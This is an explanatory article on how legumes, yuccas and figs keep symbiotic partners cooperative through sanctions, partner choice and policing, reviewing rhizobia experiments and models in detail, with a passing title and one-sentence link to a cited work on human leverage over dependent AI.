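# Host sanctions, partner choice and policing: how organisms keep cooperating partners honest, and what this says about human leverage over dependent AI

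## What problem do sanctions, partner choice and policing solve?

A mutualism is an interaction between two species in which each does better than it would without the other, even if one benefits much more. For example, bacteria in the roots of bean plants supply nitrogen and receive sugars, and moths pollinate the yuccas whose seeds their larvae eat. In many mutualisms, a larger partner, the host, houses or feeds a smaller one, the symbiont, which lives in or on it. Helping the host uses resources that the symbiont could put into its own growth and reproduction, so biologists have long asked why natural selection does not favour symbionts that take the food and shelter and give nothing back.

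Cooperation persists partly because partners that give little can face consequences. A sanction is a response to poor performance, made after the partnership has begun, that lowers the partner's reproductive success. Partner choice means preferring better partners, either before an exchange begins or by leaving a poor partner for another. In policing, members of a group suppress selfish behaviour by other members, as when honeybee workers eat the eggs of other workers. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, draws on this biology to ask how long humans could keep leverage over AI systems that rely on people.

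### Many strains in one plant

Legumes, such as beans, peas, clover and alfalfa, illustrate the problem. Their partners are rhizobia, soil bacteria that convert nitrogen gas into a form the plant can use. The plant houses the bacteria in root swellings called nodules and feeds them carbon compounds from photosynthesis. Inside a nodule, many of the bacteria turn into bacteroids, the form that fixes nitrogen. Fixing nitrogen takes energy that a bacterium could otherwise use to grow and divide.

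One plant usually carries several unrelated strains in its nodules. A strain that fixes nitrogen supplies all the energy for it, but the nitrogen goes to the whole plant, which grows and has more carbon for every nodule, including those of strains that fixed nothing. If the plant treats all nodules alike, a strain that makes up a tenth of its bacteria gets back about a tenth of the extra carbon its work makes possible. All the strains would do better if they all fixed nitrogen at a high rate, but each does better still by fixing a little less than the others. Economists call this a tragedy of the commons, after the shared pasture that herders overgraze because each keeps the gain from an extra animal and bears only part of the damage. Bever (2015) starts a general model of plants and their root symbionts from the same expectation, that symbionts that provide less should increase in frequency.

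The number of strains matters because it determines who benefits from helping. If a single strain fills every nodule, its own kin receive all the extra carbon. *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) illustrates the effect of mixing with a small calculation. A cooperator leaves one offspring and adds one to the output of every other member of its group. A cheater leaves two offspring and adds nothing. Suppose one group has five cooperators and one cheater, and another has one cooperator and five cheaters. The cooperators' share falls in both groups, from 83% to 78% in the first and from 17% to 6% in the second. But the first group produces 32 offspring and the second only 16, so the cooperators' overall share rises from 50% to 54%. If each group instead has three cooperators and three cheaters, each group produces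 9 cooperators and 15 cheaters, and the cooperators' share falls to 37.5%.

Plants that all carry a similar mixture of strains are like the even split. Cooperators lose within every plant, and the differences in bacterial output between plants are too small to make up for it.

Inheritance can remove much of the conflict. Mitochondria, the energy-producing bodies inside animal and plant cells, pass from parent to offspring, so a mitochondrion that weakens its host also weakens the hosts of its own descendants. Rhizobia, by contrast, spread by horizontal transmission, which means each new host acquires them from the environment, not from its parents. When a nodule decays, its bacteria return to the soil, and their descendants infect whatever suitable legume grows there next. That plant is unaffected by any damage the strain did to its previous host.

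Rhizobia also reproduce much faster than their hosts, which makes the problem worse. They can divide within hours, while a legume's generation lasts months or years, according to *Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* (2025), a study of a small relative of alfalfa. Cheaters are therefore much more likely to arise among the bacteria than among the plants, and a host cannot rely on evolving a new defence each time a new cheater appears.

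A cheater gives less than other partners do and gains reproductive success by it. A mutant rhizobium that fixes no nitrogen and also multiplies slowly is merely defective, and selection will remove it without any help from the plant. *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co-evolution model explains mutualism stability* (2025) models plants and the fungi that trade with their roots. It uses a definition by Jones and colleagues, under which cheating raises the actor's fitness above the average and lowers its partner's fitness below the average for such partners. In many of the simulations, no change in trading strategy met that definition, because none could benefit one organism while harming the other. Several well-known earlier models could not have produced this result, since they assumed that providing anything to a partner always lowers the provider's fitness. The incentive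 to cheat therefore has to be established for each pair of species, and cooperation should be expected to collapse only where giving less increases the giver's fitness.

### Partner fidelity and partner choice

When a partner gains by giving less, helping can persist only if more of its benefit goes to those who help. Bull and Rice (1991), in *Distinguishing Mechanisms for the Evolution of Co-operation*, distinguished two ways this can happen.

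Most theory of the time relied on partner fidelity, in which the same individuals interact repeatedly, as in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate, and each would gain in that round by refusing. But a player who refuses can lose the other's cooperation in later rounds, and that loss can outweigh the gain.

Under partner choice, the individuals interact only once, so neither can retaliate later. Cooperation depends instead on an asymmetry between them, in which one side can reward cooperative and uncooperative partners differently before any exploitation takes place. Bull and Rice thought that only a few known cases fitted this description, and suggested yuccas with their moths and figs with their wasps as possible examples.

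Later biologists broadened both terms. Partner fidelity became partner fidelity feedback, in which an organism that helps its partner benefits automatically because a healthier partner has more to give back. This requires neither retaliation nor recognition of who helped. Shou describes a community of engineered yeast in which this feedback operates alone. One strain needs the nutrient adenine and releases another nutrient, lysine. A cooperating partner needs lysine and releases adenine in return, while a cheating partner takes the lysine and returns nothing. Both kinds of partner can take the lysine, so the strain that releases it cannot favour either. On an undisturbed surface, the two cooperating strains still grow intermingled into tall mounds, while the cheaters stay low at the edges. This happens because a lysine producer surrounded only by cheaters gets no adenine and has little to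 share. When experimenters mix the cells often, they separate neighbours, and the cheaters gain the advantage.

Partner choice came to include responses made after an exchange has started. A classification by Sachs and colleagues, which Shou takes as a starting point, puts host sanctions and policing under one or other of the two headings, along with everything else that sustains cooperation. For legumes, it helps to separate sanctions from the choice of which partners to admit. *Determinants of Host Range Specificity in Legume-Rhizobia Symbiosis* (2020), a review, distinguishes the two by whether the nodule has already formed. In partner selection, the plant preferentially forms nodules with one compatible strain over another. In sanctioning, it regulates nodules once the symbiosis is under way, for instance by sending more of the products of photosynthesis to the productive ones. A plant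 might be good at one of these and bad at the other. The review found clearer evidence for selective nodule formation than for plants actively penalizing inefficient nodules, and biologists still dispute whether some apparent sanctions are only fidelity feedback acting on a part of the plant.

Policing deals with a similar conflict inside a group. A worker insect that lays her own eggs benefits from them, while the whole colony is worse off because she does less work. The other workers can remove that benefit even though they cannot leave for another colony.

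### Why a plant would penalize a poor strain

In *Sanctions and mutualism stability* (2002), West, Kiers and colleagues argued that selection is likely to favour appreciable rates of nitrogen fixation by rhizobia only in response to sanctions by the plant. They held that feedback through the whole plant is not enough to explain why rhizobia fix nitrogen.

The group's modelling had examined two rival explanations. In one, a plant with plenty of nitrogen leaks more useful compounds from its roots, and these feed relatives of the fixing bacteria in the soil nearby. In the other, nitrogen makes the plant grow, and a bigger plant has more resources for the growth of its rhizobia. Both run into the tragedy of the commons because the benefits don't go specifically to the strain that fixes nitrogen. Compounds in the soil feed any bacterium that can reach them, related or not, and a bigger plant feeds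 all its nodules. In the models, selection favoured substantial fixation only where plants supplied more resources to the nodules that fixed more nitrogen, or were less likely to let those nodules age and die.

This explains the bacteria's behaviour by the plant's, but the plant's behaviour also needs explaining. Punishment poses a well-known problem in human groups, because whoever punishes a free-rider bears the burden while everybody benefits from the better behaviour that follows. A plant that used its own resources to improve the bacteria in its soil would face the same problem, because its neighbours' seedlings would draw on those bacteria too. Selection would not favour sanctions for that shared benefit alone.

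West and colleagues proposed a model in which a plant benefits directly from imposing sanctions. The plant gets little nitrogen from carbon it sends to a nodule that fixes little. Moving that carbon to a better nodule gets the plant more nitrogen and also leaves the poor strain with less food. The plant doesn't need to deter the bacteria, and the bacteria don't need to change their behaviour in response, because strains that fix more nitrogen leave more descendants over the generations. Soybeans do something similar. When experimenters stop rhizobia from fixing nitrogen, the bacteria leave about half as many descendants.

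The plant's own interest also limits the penalty, because cutting off a mediocre nodule helps the plant only if it has a better use for the carbon. If every available strain is mediocre, a plant that starved them all would save carbon but run short of nitrogen. We should therefore expect conditional sanctions, which depend on whether a better partner is available, so the same strain can be fed in one plant and starved in another. In bargaining theory's terms, the response depends on the host's outside option, which is what a party can get if it ends the partnership.

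### How strong a sanction has to be

A simple calculation shows what a sanction has to achieve. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any species.

Suppose a cooperating strain has a reproductive success of 1. A cheater that does not help its host saves energy and reproduces 30% more, so without a sanction its success is 1.3. If the host's sanction removes 60% of the cheater's reproduction, the cheater's success falls to 1.3 × 0.4 = 0.52, about half that of a cooperator. A sanction that removed only about 23% would be enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

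But some cheaters may escape. They may go undetected, or they may live in a mixed nodule, one that holds more than one strain, where the nitrogen from a better strain keeps the carbon coming. Call the shielded fraction of cheaters *m*. Only the other 1 − *m* suffer the sanction, and the average success of cheaters becomes

1.3 × (1 − 0.6(1 − *m*)).

| Fraction of cheaters shielded (*m*) | Average success of cheaters (cooperators = 1) |
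|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.30 |

Cheaters decline when *m* is below about 0.62, and the decline slows as *m* rises. Above that value they spread, even though each cheater the sanction reaches loses more than half its offspring.

Making the sanction more severe helps only modestly. If it killed every cheater it reached, only the shielded ones would survive, cheaters' average output would be 1.3 × *m*, and they would still outperform cooperators on average once *m* passed about 0.77. With a 60% penalty, that threshold is 0.62. More generally, if cheating brings a proportional gain *g* and the sanction removes a fraction *s* of a cheater's output, cooperators stay ahead as long as *s*(1 − *m*) is greater than *g*/(1 + *g*). The left-hand side is the average penalty over all cheaters, so a mild sanction that reaches nearly all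 of them can do better than a harsh one that misses most.

The calculation also assumes that the plant never penalizes cooperators by mistake. If cooperators lose a tenth of their output because some of them share penalized nodules with cheaters, their success falls to 0.9, and cheating becomes advantageous at an *m* of about 0.49.

### Detecting, aiming and withholding

For the penalty to be large enough, the host must detect poor performance, aim the penalty at the right partner and withhold something the partner needs.

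Hosts cannot reliably screen out bad partners before infection. Legumes and rhizobia exchange chemical signals beforehand, but the signals show only that a bacterium can enter a root, not that it will fix nitrogen once inside. The *Medicago* study lists ways a bacterium can have the right signals and still fix no nitrogen. Bacteria that fix none can pick up the signalling genes on a plasmid, a small piece of DNA that passes between cells. A good partner can also lose a gene essential for fixation through mutation while keeping its signals intact. A host that judged only at entry would admit both, so it has to respond to the nitrogen fixation itself, after the nodule has formed and the host has already supplied it with carbon.

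How precisely a plant can reward good partners and punish bad ones depends on how finely it can divide the resources it gives them. Steidinger (2015) modelled hosts that discriminate between modules, which are compartments, such as nodules, that the host can give more or less. Cheaters tend to outcompete mutualists within a module when providing the service lowers a partner's fitness, but the host's allocation between modules can give mutualists the advantage. The outcome depends on the balance between these two effects, and the more partners share a module, the more strongly the host has to discriminate to keep the mutualism stable. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions*, a conference abstract, reports that DNA fingerprinting found mixed nodules, which contain more than one strain, to be common in annual lupines in the field. Some plants may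 be able to target bacteria more finely than by whole nodule. According to *Managing Friends and Foes* (2024), plants can punish less beneficial symbionts by inducing senescence in the particular plant cells that those bacteria inhabit.

To affect the next generation of rhizobia, the penalty has to reach bacteria that can still reproduce. In some legumes, including peas, bacteroids no longer can. Starving them saves the plant carbon, but it changes the next generation only if the shortage also reaches their undifferentiated relatives in the same nodule, which return to the soil. In soybeans, bacteroids can still reproduce, so cutting their supply directly affects the strain's descendants.

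Leverage is the ability to withhold something a partner needs, or to impose a penalty that matters to it. A legume has leverage over rhizobia to the extent that they multiply better in nodules than elsewhere, and the difference can be very large. *An evolutionary perspective on increasing net benefits to crops from symbiotic microbes* (2022), a review, cites an estimate that more than 99% of the rhizobia in a soybean field are inside nodules, and reports that the release of bacteria from ageing soybean nodules can raise their numbers in the soil up to 200-fold. One strain occupied only 7% of the nodules in its field, yet it was ten times as abundant in soil where the soybeans had aged in place as in soil where experimenters had removed the plants before the nodules broke down. Five years later, it was still five times as abundant.

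By these numbers, the soil is a poor alternative to a nodule for a rhizobium, which is why a plant can affect it so much by reducing the nodule's supply. But the numbers come mostly from soybeans, and selection acts on the bacteria in both the soil and the nodule. A strain that multiplied well in the soil between hosts would lose a smaller share of its lifetime reproduction to the same sanction.

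## How do legumes penalize bacteria that fix no nitrogen?

Legumes restrict the supply of oxygen or carbon to nodules that fix little nitrogen, and these nodules stay small. Biologists have shown this by stopping bacteria from fixing nitrogen and comparing their nodules with normal ones, often on the same plant. It is harder to show that the bacteria leave fewer descendants as a result. Some experiments found that they do, others found no effect, and in peas the effect depends on the nodule's age.

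### Carbon for nitrogen

The plant sends sugar, mostly sucrose, from its leaves to the nodule. Nodule cells store some of this carbon as starch and convert some into small organic acids called dicarboxylates, such as malate and succinate. The bacteroids take up these acids and break them down to power nitrogenase, the enzyme that turns nitrogen gas into ammonia. The plant uses the ammonia to make glutamine, an amino acid whose level reflects how much nitrogen the plant has.

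Bacteroids need oxygen to burn their fuel, but oxygen destroys nitrogenase. A barrier in the outer part of the nodule therefore slows the entry of gas. Inside, leghaemoglobin, a relative of the haemoglobin in blood, carries oxygen to the bacteroids while keeping the concentration of free oxygen very low. Leghaemoglobin also gives working nodules their pink colour. The plant can make the barrier more or less permeable, so it controls the bacteroids' oxygen as well as their fuel.

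### Soybeans without nitrogen gas

West, Kiers and colleagues had argued for sanctions mainly from models. In 2003, members of the group published a direct test in soybeans. They used a single cooperative strain because natural strains differ in many ways besides nitrogen fixation, which would have made a comparison between a good strain and a bad one hard to interpret. To stop the strain from fixing nitrogen, they replaced the air around the nodules with a mixture of 80% argon, an inert gas, and 20% oxygen, which contained only about 0.03% nitrogen.

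Nitrogenase works at half its maximum rate when nitrogen makes up about 3% of the gas. By the standard formula for enzymes, its rate at *c*% nitrogen is proportional to *c*/(*c* + 3). That gives about 0.96 for 80% nitrogen and about 0.01 for the argon mixture, so fixation should fall to about 1% of normal.

The experimenters applied the treatment at three scales.

| Part of the plant in argon | Replicates | When they counted the bacteria |
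|---|---|---|
| Whole root system | 11 pairs | Three months after planting |
| Half of the root system | 12 plants | Five weeks after transplanting |
| Single nodule | 6 repeat experiments | After 10 days of treatment |

At every scale, the bacteria that could fix nitrogen reached higher numbers in the nodules. Preventing fixation cut the bacteria's reproductive success by about half. Nodules with fixing bacteria also released twice as many rhizobia into the surrounding sand or nutrient solution. When the experimenters moved bacteria from crushed nodules into sterile sand, those that had been fixing nitrogen survived better over the next five months.

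The whole-plant test is the weakest evidence for sanctions, because a plant with no nitrogen supply grows poorly and has less carbon for all its nodules. In the other two tests, the same plant fed nodules with nitrogen and nodules without it, so poor growth of the whole plant cannot explain a difference between them. The single-nodule test started with two nodules of equal size on each plant, one in argon and one in a normal gas mixture. Ten days later, the nodule with nitrogen weighed more and held more bacteria, in total and per gram of nodule.

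The experimenters calculated that a shortage of nitrogen for the bacteria's own growth was unlikely to explain the results in argon. In less than an hour, bacteroids at full output fix enough nitrogen to double their numbers. At 1% of that rate, they could still have quadrupled during the 10 days of the single-nodule test, even if the plant had given them no nitrogen.

By the calculation in the previous section, if every cheater were penalized, halving a strain's reproduction would outweigh the gain from cheating unless cheating doubled the strain's output. But the argon experiment did not measure that gain. Without nitrogen gas, nitrogenase keeps using energy and gives off hydrogen, which the experimenters measured to confirm that fixation had stopped. A real cheater would save this energy.

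### Less oxygen or less sugar?

The experimenters also investigated how soybeans impose the penalty. Leghaemoglobin absorbs light differently when it carries oxygen, so they could estimate the oxygen inside a nodule by shining light through it, without cutting it open. Within 48 hours of the switch to argon, the oxygen concentration inside the nodules and the permeability of the barrier had both fallen compared with the controls.

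A cut in the sugar supply should instead have raised the oxygen level inside the nodule, because bacteria with less fuel respire more slowly and use less oxygen. The experimenters also gave the nodules so much oxygen that only the fuel supply could limit respiration. Respiration then did not differ significantly between the nodules in argon and the controls, which suggests that both had enough fuel.

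The barrier becomes more permeable when soil nitrogen is scarce, so the fall in permeability under argon doesn't look like a general reaction to nitrogen shortage. The experimenters concluded that soybeans respond specifically to the bacteria's failure to fix nitrogen, and may penalize them mainly by reducing their oxygen.

These measurements come from only six repeat experiments on soybeans, and the lack of a significant difference in respiration does not rule out a small shortage of fuel. Later work on peas found that the carbon supply to poor nodules does fall, so legumes may use different methods or combine them.

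### Partial cheating and a contrary result

Most poor strains in nature fix some nitrogen, so it matters how plants treat partial failure. If a plant penalized only nodules below a fixed minimum, selection would favour strains that fixed just enough to stay above it. A penalty that grew as fixation fell would favour higher fixation at every level.

A follow-up experiment in 2006 varied the nitrogen in the gas so that soybean rhizobia fixed at about 1%, 17%, 33%, 50% or 100% of their potential. The bacteria's reproductive success rose with their rate of fixation, which suggests that soybeans adjust the penalty to how much nitrogen the bacteria fix. Supplying external nitrogen made the sanctions more severe. *Nitrogen fertilization nullifies host sanctions against non-fixing rhizobia* (2025) reports the opposite effect in a different legume, *Lotus japonicus*.

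*Lotus japonicus alters in planta fitness of Mesorhizobium loti* also describes a graded relationship. Researchers inoculated each plant with one of three nearly identical strains, then compared the plant's growth with the number of bacteria in its nodules. In a growth chamber, plants that had benefited more from their strain had more bacteria per nodule, although plant growth accounted for only about 18% of the variation after six weeks and 23% after eight. In a greenhouse, the relationship was not statistically significant. Each plant carried only one strain, so the growth-chamber result could be partner fidelity feedback, in which a larger plant has more carbon for all its nodules.

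Experiments with mutant bacteria, however, have found no evidence of sanctions in soybeans. Marco, Talbi and Bedmar inoculated plants with a normal strain and a mutant derived from it that formed nodules equally well but had no nitrogenase activity. They found no evidence that the plants reduced the mutant's viability in the nodules (*Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction*, 2013). An earlier split-root experiment by Marco, Pérez-Arnedo and colleagues also found no evidence of sanctions after four weeks, either in the survival of the bacteroids or in a molecular marker of nodule ageing (*A mechanistic molecular test of the plant-sanction hypothesis in legume–rhizobia mutualism*, 2009).

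The age of the nodules may explain part of the disagreement. Westhoek, Field and colleagues (2017), in *Policing the legume-Rhizobium symbiosis*, note that one soybean study with a non-fixing mutant examined only nodules up to five weeks old, and that bacteria may lose viability later. But the single-nodule test in argon found a clear effect less than four weeks after inoculation, so age is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

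The energy that a mutant saves by not fixing nitrogen could also hide the penalty. If the plant halves the resources for a nodule but the mutant uses the saved energy to grow, the two effects could cancel out. However, a reviewer of *Spatio-temporal control of mutualism in legumes helps spread symbiotic nitrogen fixation*, a study of the legume *Mimosa*, pointed out that the paper gave no evidence that a non-fixing strain automatically uses spared resources to increase its own fitness. An experiment that put the mutant and the argon treatment on the same plants could measure the saving separately from the penalty.

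### Peas cannot keep non-fixing strains out

A plant would waste less carbon if it could reject bad strains before they formed nodules, and several studies have claimed that legumes do this. Westhoek and colleagues argue that these studies are hard to interpret because they rarely compare strains that differ only in nitrogen fixation. A strain that swims better, attaches to roots more firmly or produces antibiotics against its rivals could fill more nodules whether or not the plant preferred it.

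To avoid this problem, they disabled *nifH*, a gene essential to nitrogenase, in a strain that infects peas. The mutant was otherwise identical to its parent. They gave each strain a marker gene, so that a stain turned one strain's nodules blue and the other's magenta. They then inoculated peas with the fixing and non-fixing strains in ratios of 1:10, 1:1 and 10:1.

After three weeks, the fixing strain's share of the nodules almost exactly matched its share of the inoculum. The slope of the line relating the two shares was 0.99 (95% confidence interval 0.95 to 1.02). If peas preferred the fixing strain, its share of the nodules should have been larger than its share of the inoculum. With an average of 183 nodules on each plant, even a modest preference should have been visible.

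Once nodules had formed, the peas invested less in those that fixed no nitrogen. Fixing nodules averaged 1.20 mm² in area, while non-fixing nodules on the same plants averaged about 0.52 mm². However, nodule size does not show how many bacteria would survive to infect another plant.

Legumes still reject many bacteria, and they may favour strains whose signals suit them. However, peas could not detect the loss of nitrogen fixation in a strain that kept the right signals.

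### Conditional sanctions

A plant could penalize a nodule for providing less nitrogen than a fixed standard, or for providing less than its other nodules do. In 2021, the same Oxford laboratory tested this by giving each pea plant two of three strains that differed only in how much nitrogen they fixed. One was the normal strain, one fixed none, and one fixed about 30% as much as normal (Underwood, Jorrin and colleagues, 2026, *Pea plants conditionally sanction less effectively fixing rhizobia*).

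The plants sanctioned the intermediate strain when the other strain was the normal one, but not when the other strain fixed nothing. The sanctioned nodules stayed small and white. Their carbon supply fell before they differed in size, and they fixed nitrogen more slowly. At later stages, they also held fewer living bacteria.

The intermediate strain was the same in both cases, so a fixed standard cannot explain the difference. This is what we would expect if a sanction benefits a plant only when the plant has a better use for the carbon.

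Underwood and Poole (2026), in *Resource allocation to pea plant nodules impacted by nitrogen fixation potential*, examined how this comparison works. They first varied the ratio of the normal strain to the intermediate strain in the inoculum from 1:9 to 9:1. The intermediate strain's nodules grew larger as its share of the nodules rose, and that share accounted for 73% of the variation in their size. When the intermediate strain occupied most of the nodules, its nodules were nearly as large as normal ones. The size of the normal strain's nodules did not change significantly.

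A plant with only a few good nodules cannot get enough nitrogen from those alone, so it has to keep feeding the others. This may help poor strains persist in the soil, since a strain can avoid much of the penalty when it is common.

Next, they divided each plant's roots between two pots. When one pot held the normal strain and the other held the intermediate strain, the intermediate nodules were still much smaller. Nodule sizes were about the same when both pots held both strains. Signals passing between neighbouring nodules could not have produced the size difference between separate pots, so the plant must compare nodules across its whole root system.

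Finally, they tested how small a difference peas can detect by adding a strain that fixed about 67% as much nitrogen as the normal one. The intermediate strain fixed about 43% as much as the normal one in their measurements, somewhat more than the earlier figure. The table shows how the size of each strain's nodules changed compared with nodules on plants that carried only that strain.

| Strain (fixation rate) | Competing strain | Effect on nodule size |
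|---|---|---|
| 67% | Normal (100%) | Smaller |
| 67% | Intermediate (43%) | No significant change |
| Intermediate (43%) | Normal (100%) | Smaller |
| Intermediate (43%) | 67% | Smaller |
| Normal (100%) | Either of the others | No significant change |

Peas can therefore distinguish between strains whose fixation rates differ by about a quarter of the normal rate. The experiment doesn't show whether they could also detect a strain that fixes 90% or 95% as much as the best. It measured only the five largest nodules of each strain on each plant or root half and didn't count the bacteria inside, so it is evidence about the plant's investment more than about bacterial reproduction.

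Biologists do not yet know how a plant makes the comparison. It probably combines a signal of each nodule's nitrogen output with a signal of the whole plant's nitrogen supply. Underwood and Poole suggest that plant hormones may link the two by affecting SnRK1, an enzyme that nodules need to produce malate. They propose testing this in pea mutants that cannot make one of those hormones, abscisic acid. If these mutants failed to sanction poor strains properly, that would suggest the hormone is involved.

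They also consider a simpler explanation, in which carbon flows to the nodules that use the most energy. Nitrogen fixation takes a lot of energy, so a nodule that fixed more would draw in more carbon, and the plant would not need a separate mechanism to measure its output. This competition could also produce a conditional response, because a mediocre nodule would lose more of its carbon supply when stronger nodules were present.

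However, a plant that worked this way would also feed a strain that used its energy to reproduce and fixed no nitrogen. Underwood and Poole consider the explanation inconsistent with earlier experiments. Nitrogenase keeps using energy in argon but produces almost no ammonia. In the argon tests, soybeans still restricted the oxygen supply to the nodules within two days, which suggests that they were responding to the missing nitrogen.

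### What changes inside the nodule

*Inhibition of rhizobial cheaters by the host Medicago truncatula* gives the most detailed account of the chemistry. A *nifH* mutant stopped nitrogen fixation in some plants, and argon stopped it in others. A third group received normal bacteria and a large amount of nitrogen fertilizer, which also causes legumes to shut down the symbiosis. The fertilized plants had plenty of nitrogen and the others had little, so changes that appeared in all of these treatments were unlikely to result from nitrogen shortage alone.

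Several changes would limit the bacteria's food. In normal nodules, starch formed a narrow band between the growing tip and the zone where the bacteria fix nitrogen. In nodules with the mutant, starch built up through much of the tissue, which suggests that the plant was storing carbon instead of passing it to the bacteroids. Sucrose and similar sugars decreased in every treatment. Succinate, one of the acids that feed bacteroids, also decreased, although its decrease in argon was not statistically significant.

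The plants also made less leghaemoglobin, which may have reduced the bacteria's oxygen supply, and fewer of the peptides that turn rhizobia into bacteroids. They made more of the proteins that plants use against disease, including enzymes that make lignin, which stiffens cell walls. Healthy nodules keep many of these defences low because the defences would otherwise harm the rhizobia.

The bacteria changed too. They made less nitrogenase and less of the protein that takes up dicarboxylates, and more of the proteins that free-living bacteria use to take up sugars, move and divide. The researchers suggest that each partner's withdrawal reinforces the other's, so the symbiosis breaks down further.

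These sanctions do not seem to kill the bacteria quickly. Researchers tested for this with a green dye that enters all cells and a red dye that enters only those with damaged membranes. Nodules with the mutant had fewer infected plant cells, and some of these looked as if their bacteria were dying. But many of the bacteria were still alive after three weeks, and there was no clear evidence that sanctions had reduced their viability. The researchers concluded that the plant mainly limits how much the bacteria grow and multiply.

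The study shows which changes accompany a sanction, but not which of them harm the bacteria. The defensive proteins, for example, might attack the bacteria or just accompany the nodule's early ageing. Each plant also carried only one type of bacterium, so no plant had to divide its carbon between good and bad nodules. Experiments with plants that each lack one response, such as the ability to withhold carbon, would better show what each response contributes.

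### When bacteroids cannot reproduce

Pea and alfalfa bacteroids, unlike those of soybeans, cannot reproduce, so a sanction affects the next generation only if it also reaches the undifferentiated bacteria in the nodule. In a nodule with only one strain, those bacteria are genetically identical to the bacteroids, so the strain could still leave fewer descendants if the plant cut off the whole nodule.

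A 2011 experiment on peas and alfalfa exposed half of each plant's root system to argon and oxygen, without nitrogen, while the other half stayed in normal air. In both species, the nodules in argon contained fewer reproductive rhizobia. Plants can therefore impose sanctions that matter for evolution even when bacteroids have lost the ability to reproduce.

Underwood and colleagues measured bacteroids and undifferentiated bacteria in pea nodules with flow cytometry, a method that passes cells one at a time through a laser beam and records their size and fluorescence. They compared the intermediate strain's nodules on plants it shared with the normal strain, where it was sanctioned, with its nodules on plants it shared with a strain that fixed no nitrogen. After 28 days, the sanctioned nodules contained significantly fewer bacteroids. Their undifferentiated bacteria were also smaller, a sign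 of starvation, but not significantly fewer.

The strain that fixed no nitrogen had more undifferentiated bacteria in its nodules than the normal strain did. Underwood and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The undifferentiated bacteria may feed on dying bacteroids, or nitrogen fixation may normally slow their division, so that a strain that never starts fixing nitrogen multiplies for longer.

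So at 28 days, the sanctions had mostly removed cells that could never have reproduced. If the nodules had released their bacteria then, the intermediate strain would have had little or no disadvantage in numbers, and the non-fixing strain would have had an advantage.

The case for a fitness cost depends on what happens later. The 2021 pea experiment also found no significant fall in living bacteria at 28 days, but by 56 days the number in sanctioned nodules had dropped sharply. Together, the pea studies suggest this sequence:

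| Days after inoculation | Change in sanctioned pea nodules |
|---|---|
| 16 | Nodules are smaller and rounder |
| 28 | Bacteroids are fewer, and undifferentiated bacteria are smaller |
| 35 | Infected plant cells lose their shape |
| 56 | The number of living undifferentiated bacteria has fallen sharply |

The claim that pea sanctions reduce bacterial fitness is therefore reasonable, but it needs the support of the later counts and the argon experiment. The size of the effect in a field will depend on how long sanctioned nodules last before they release their bacteria, and on whether starved bacteria survive as well in soil as larger ones. Westhoek and colleagues propose inoculating a first generation of plants with both strains, then growing several more in the same soil to see how quickly the non-fixing strain disappears. This would include every stage at which the strain might increase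 or decline.

### Mixed nodules

In the cases so far, each nodule held only one strain. When a nodule holds both a strain that fixes nitrogen and one that doesn't, cutting off the whole nodule also harms the strain that fixes nitrogen, but continuing to feed the nodule supports the one that doesn't.

The proportion of mixed nodules varies greatly. Westhoek and colleagues found that about 2% of their pea nodules contained both the fixing and the non-fixing strain. They explained the frequency with a simple model, in which two bacteria sometimes enter a nodule together by chance:

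*F* = *pqε*

Here *F* is the frequency of mixed nodules, *p* and *q* are the proportions of the two strains in the soil, and *ε* is the probability that two bacteria enter the same nodule. Mixed nodules should be most common when the strains are equally abundant. Changing the ratio from 10:1 to 1:1 raises *pq* from about 0.08 to 0.25, and in the experiment it raised the odds of a mixed nodule about 3.5 times. More bacteria in the soil also produced more mixed nodules. Published estimates of their frequency range from 2% to 74%, so a figure from one set of pots is weak evidence of the frequency in any particular field.

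A plant might still be able to penalize only the poor strain in a mixed nodule. Each infected plant cell contains only one strain, and the two strains occupy different parts of the nodule, so the plant could in principle shut down the cells with the poor strain and keep feeding the rest. Biologists call this cell-autonomous sanctioning.

Underwood and colleagues looked for sanctions against individual cells in 21 mixed pea nodules, which contained both the normal strain and the non-fixing strain. Such sanctions should have left the non-fixing strain with fewer bacteroids and smaller undifferentiated bacteria than the normal strain. Neither difference was statistically significant. Under the microscope, some mixed nodules looked healthy throughout. In others, plant cells had burst, but those with the normal strain burst as often as those with the non-fixing strain.

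The peas did sanction mixed nodules as a whole. These nodules had fewer bacteroids than nodules with only the normal strain, but more than nodules with only the non-fixing strain. This fits the plant responding to a nodule's total output, since a mixed nodule should fix an intermediate amount of nitrogen. Underwood and colleagues conclude that a poor strain gains little by sharing a nodule with a good one, because it lowers the nodule's output and the plant then penalizes both strains.

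Their counts at 28 days partly support this. Mixed nodules contained fewer undifferentiated bacteria, counting both strains, than nodules with only the non-fixing strain, so that strain did not increase its numbers by sharing. But within mixed nodules, it had significantly more undifferentiated bacteria than the normal strain. A sanction on the whole nodule would not remove that advantage and would also penalize the strain that had supplied the nitrogen. The study did not count bacteria in mixed nodules at 56 days, when the penalty on single-strain nodules becomes clear.

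Studies of other legumes have found evidence for sanctions on individual cells. In *Lotus japonicus*, its relative *Acmispon strigosus* and *Mimosa pudica*, plant cells containing an ineffective strain aged early, while cells containing a better strain in the same nodule did not. Underwood and colleagues point out that the bacteroids in all of these plants can still reproduce. Shutting down a cell in these plants therefore removes bacteria that could have left descendants. In peas, it would mostly remove bacteroids that cannot reproduce, while the undifferentiated bacteria would escape. For this reason, R. Ford Denison suggested in 2000 that cell-level sanctions would not work in plants like peas.

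Soybeans do not fit the pattern. Their bacteroids can reproduce, but a study of mixed soybean nodules found no significant chemical difference between the parts with fixing bacteria and the parts with non-fixing bacteria. Different methods may explain some of the contrast, because the evidence from *Lotus*, *Acmispon* and *Mimosa* is based on when cells age, while the soybean study measured metabolites. Cells with similar chemistry at one moment could still age at different times, so following mixed soybean nodules until they break down would give a fairer comparison.

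## How do yuccas and figs respond to pollinators that take too much?

Yuccas and figs depend on insects that pollinate their flowers and also lay eggs in them, and whose young use up some of the seeds. Yuccas drop most of their flowers, and some yuccas are more likely to drop those with many eggs or little pollen. Many fig trees drop or undersupply figs that received eggs but no pollen, and the insects inside often die. The evidence that poor pollinators lose more offspring than good ones is much stronger for figs, because researchers could keep a wasp from collecting pollen and then count its surviving young.

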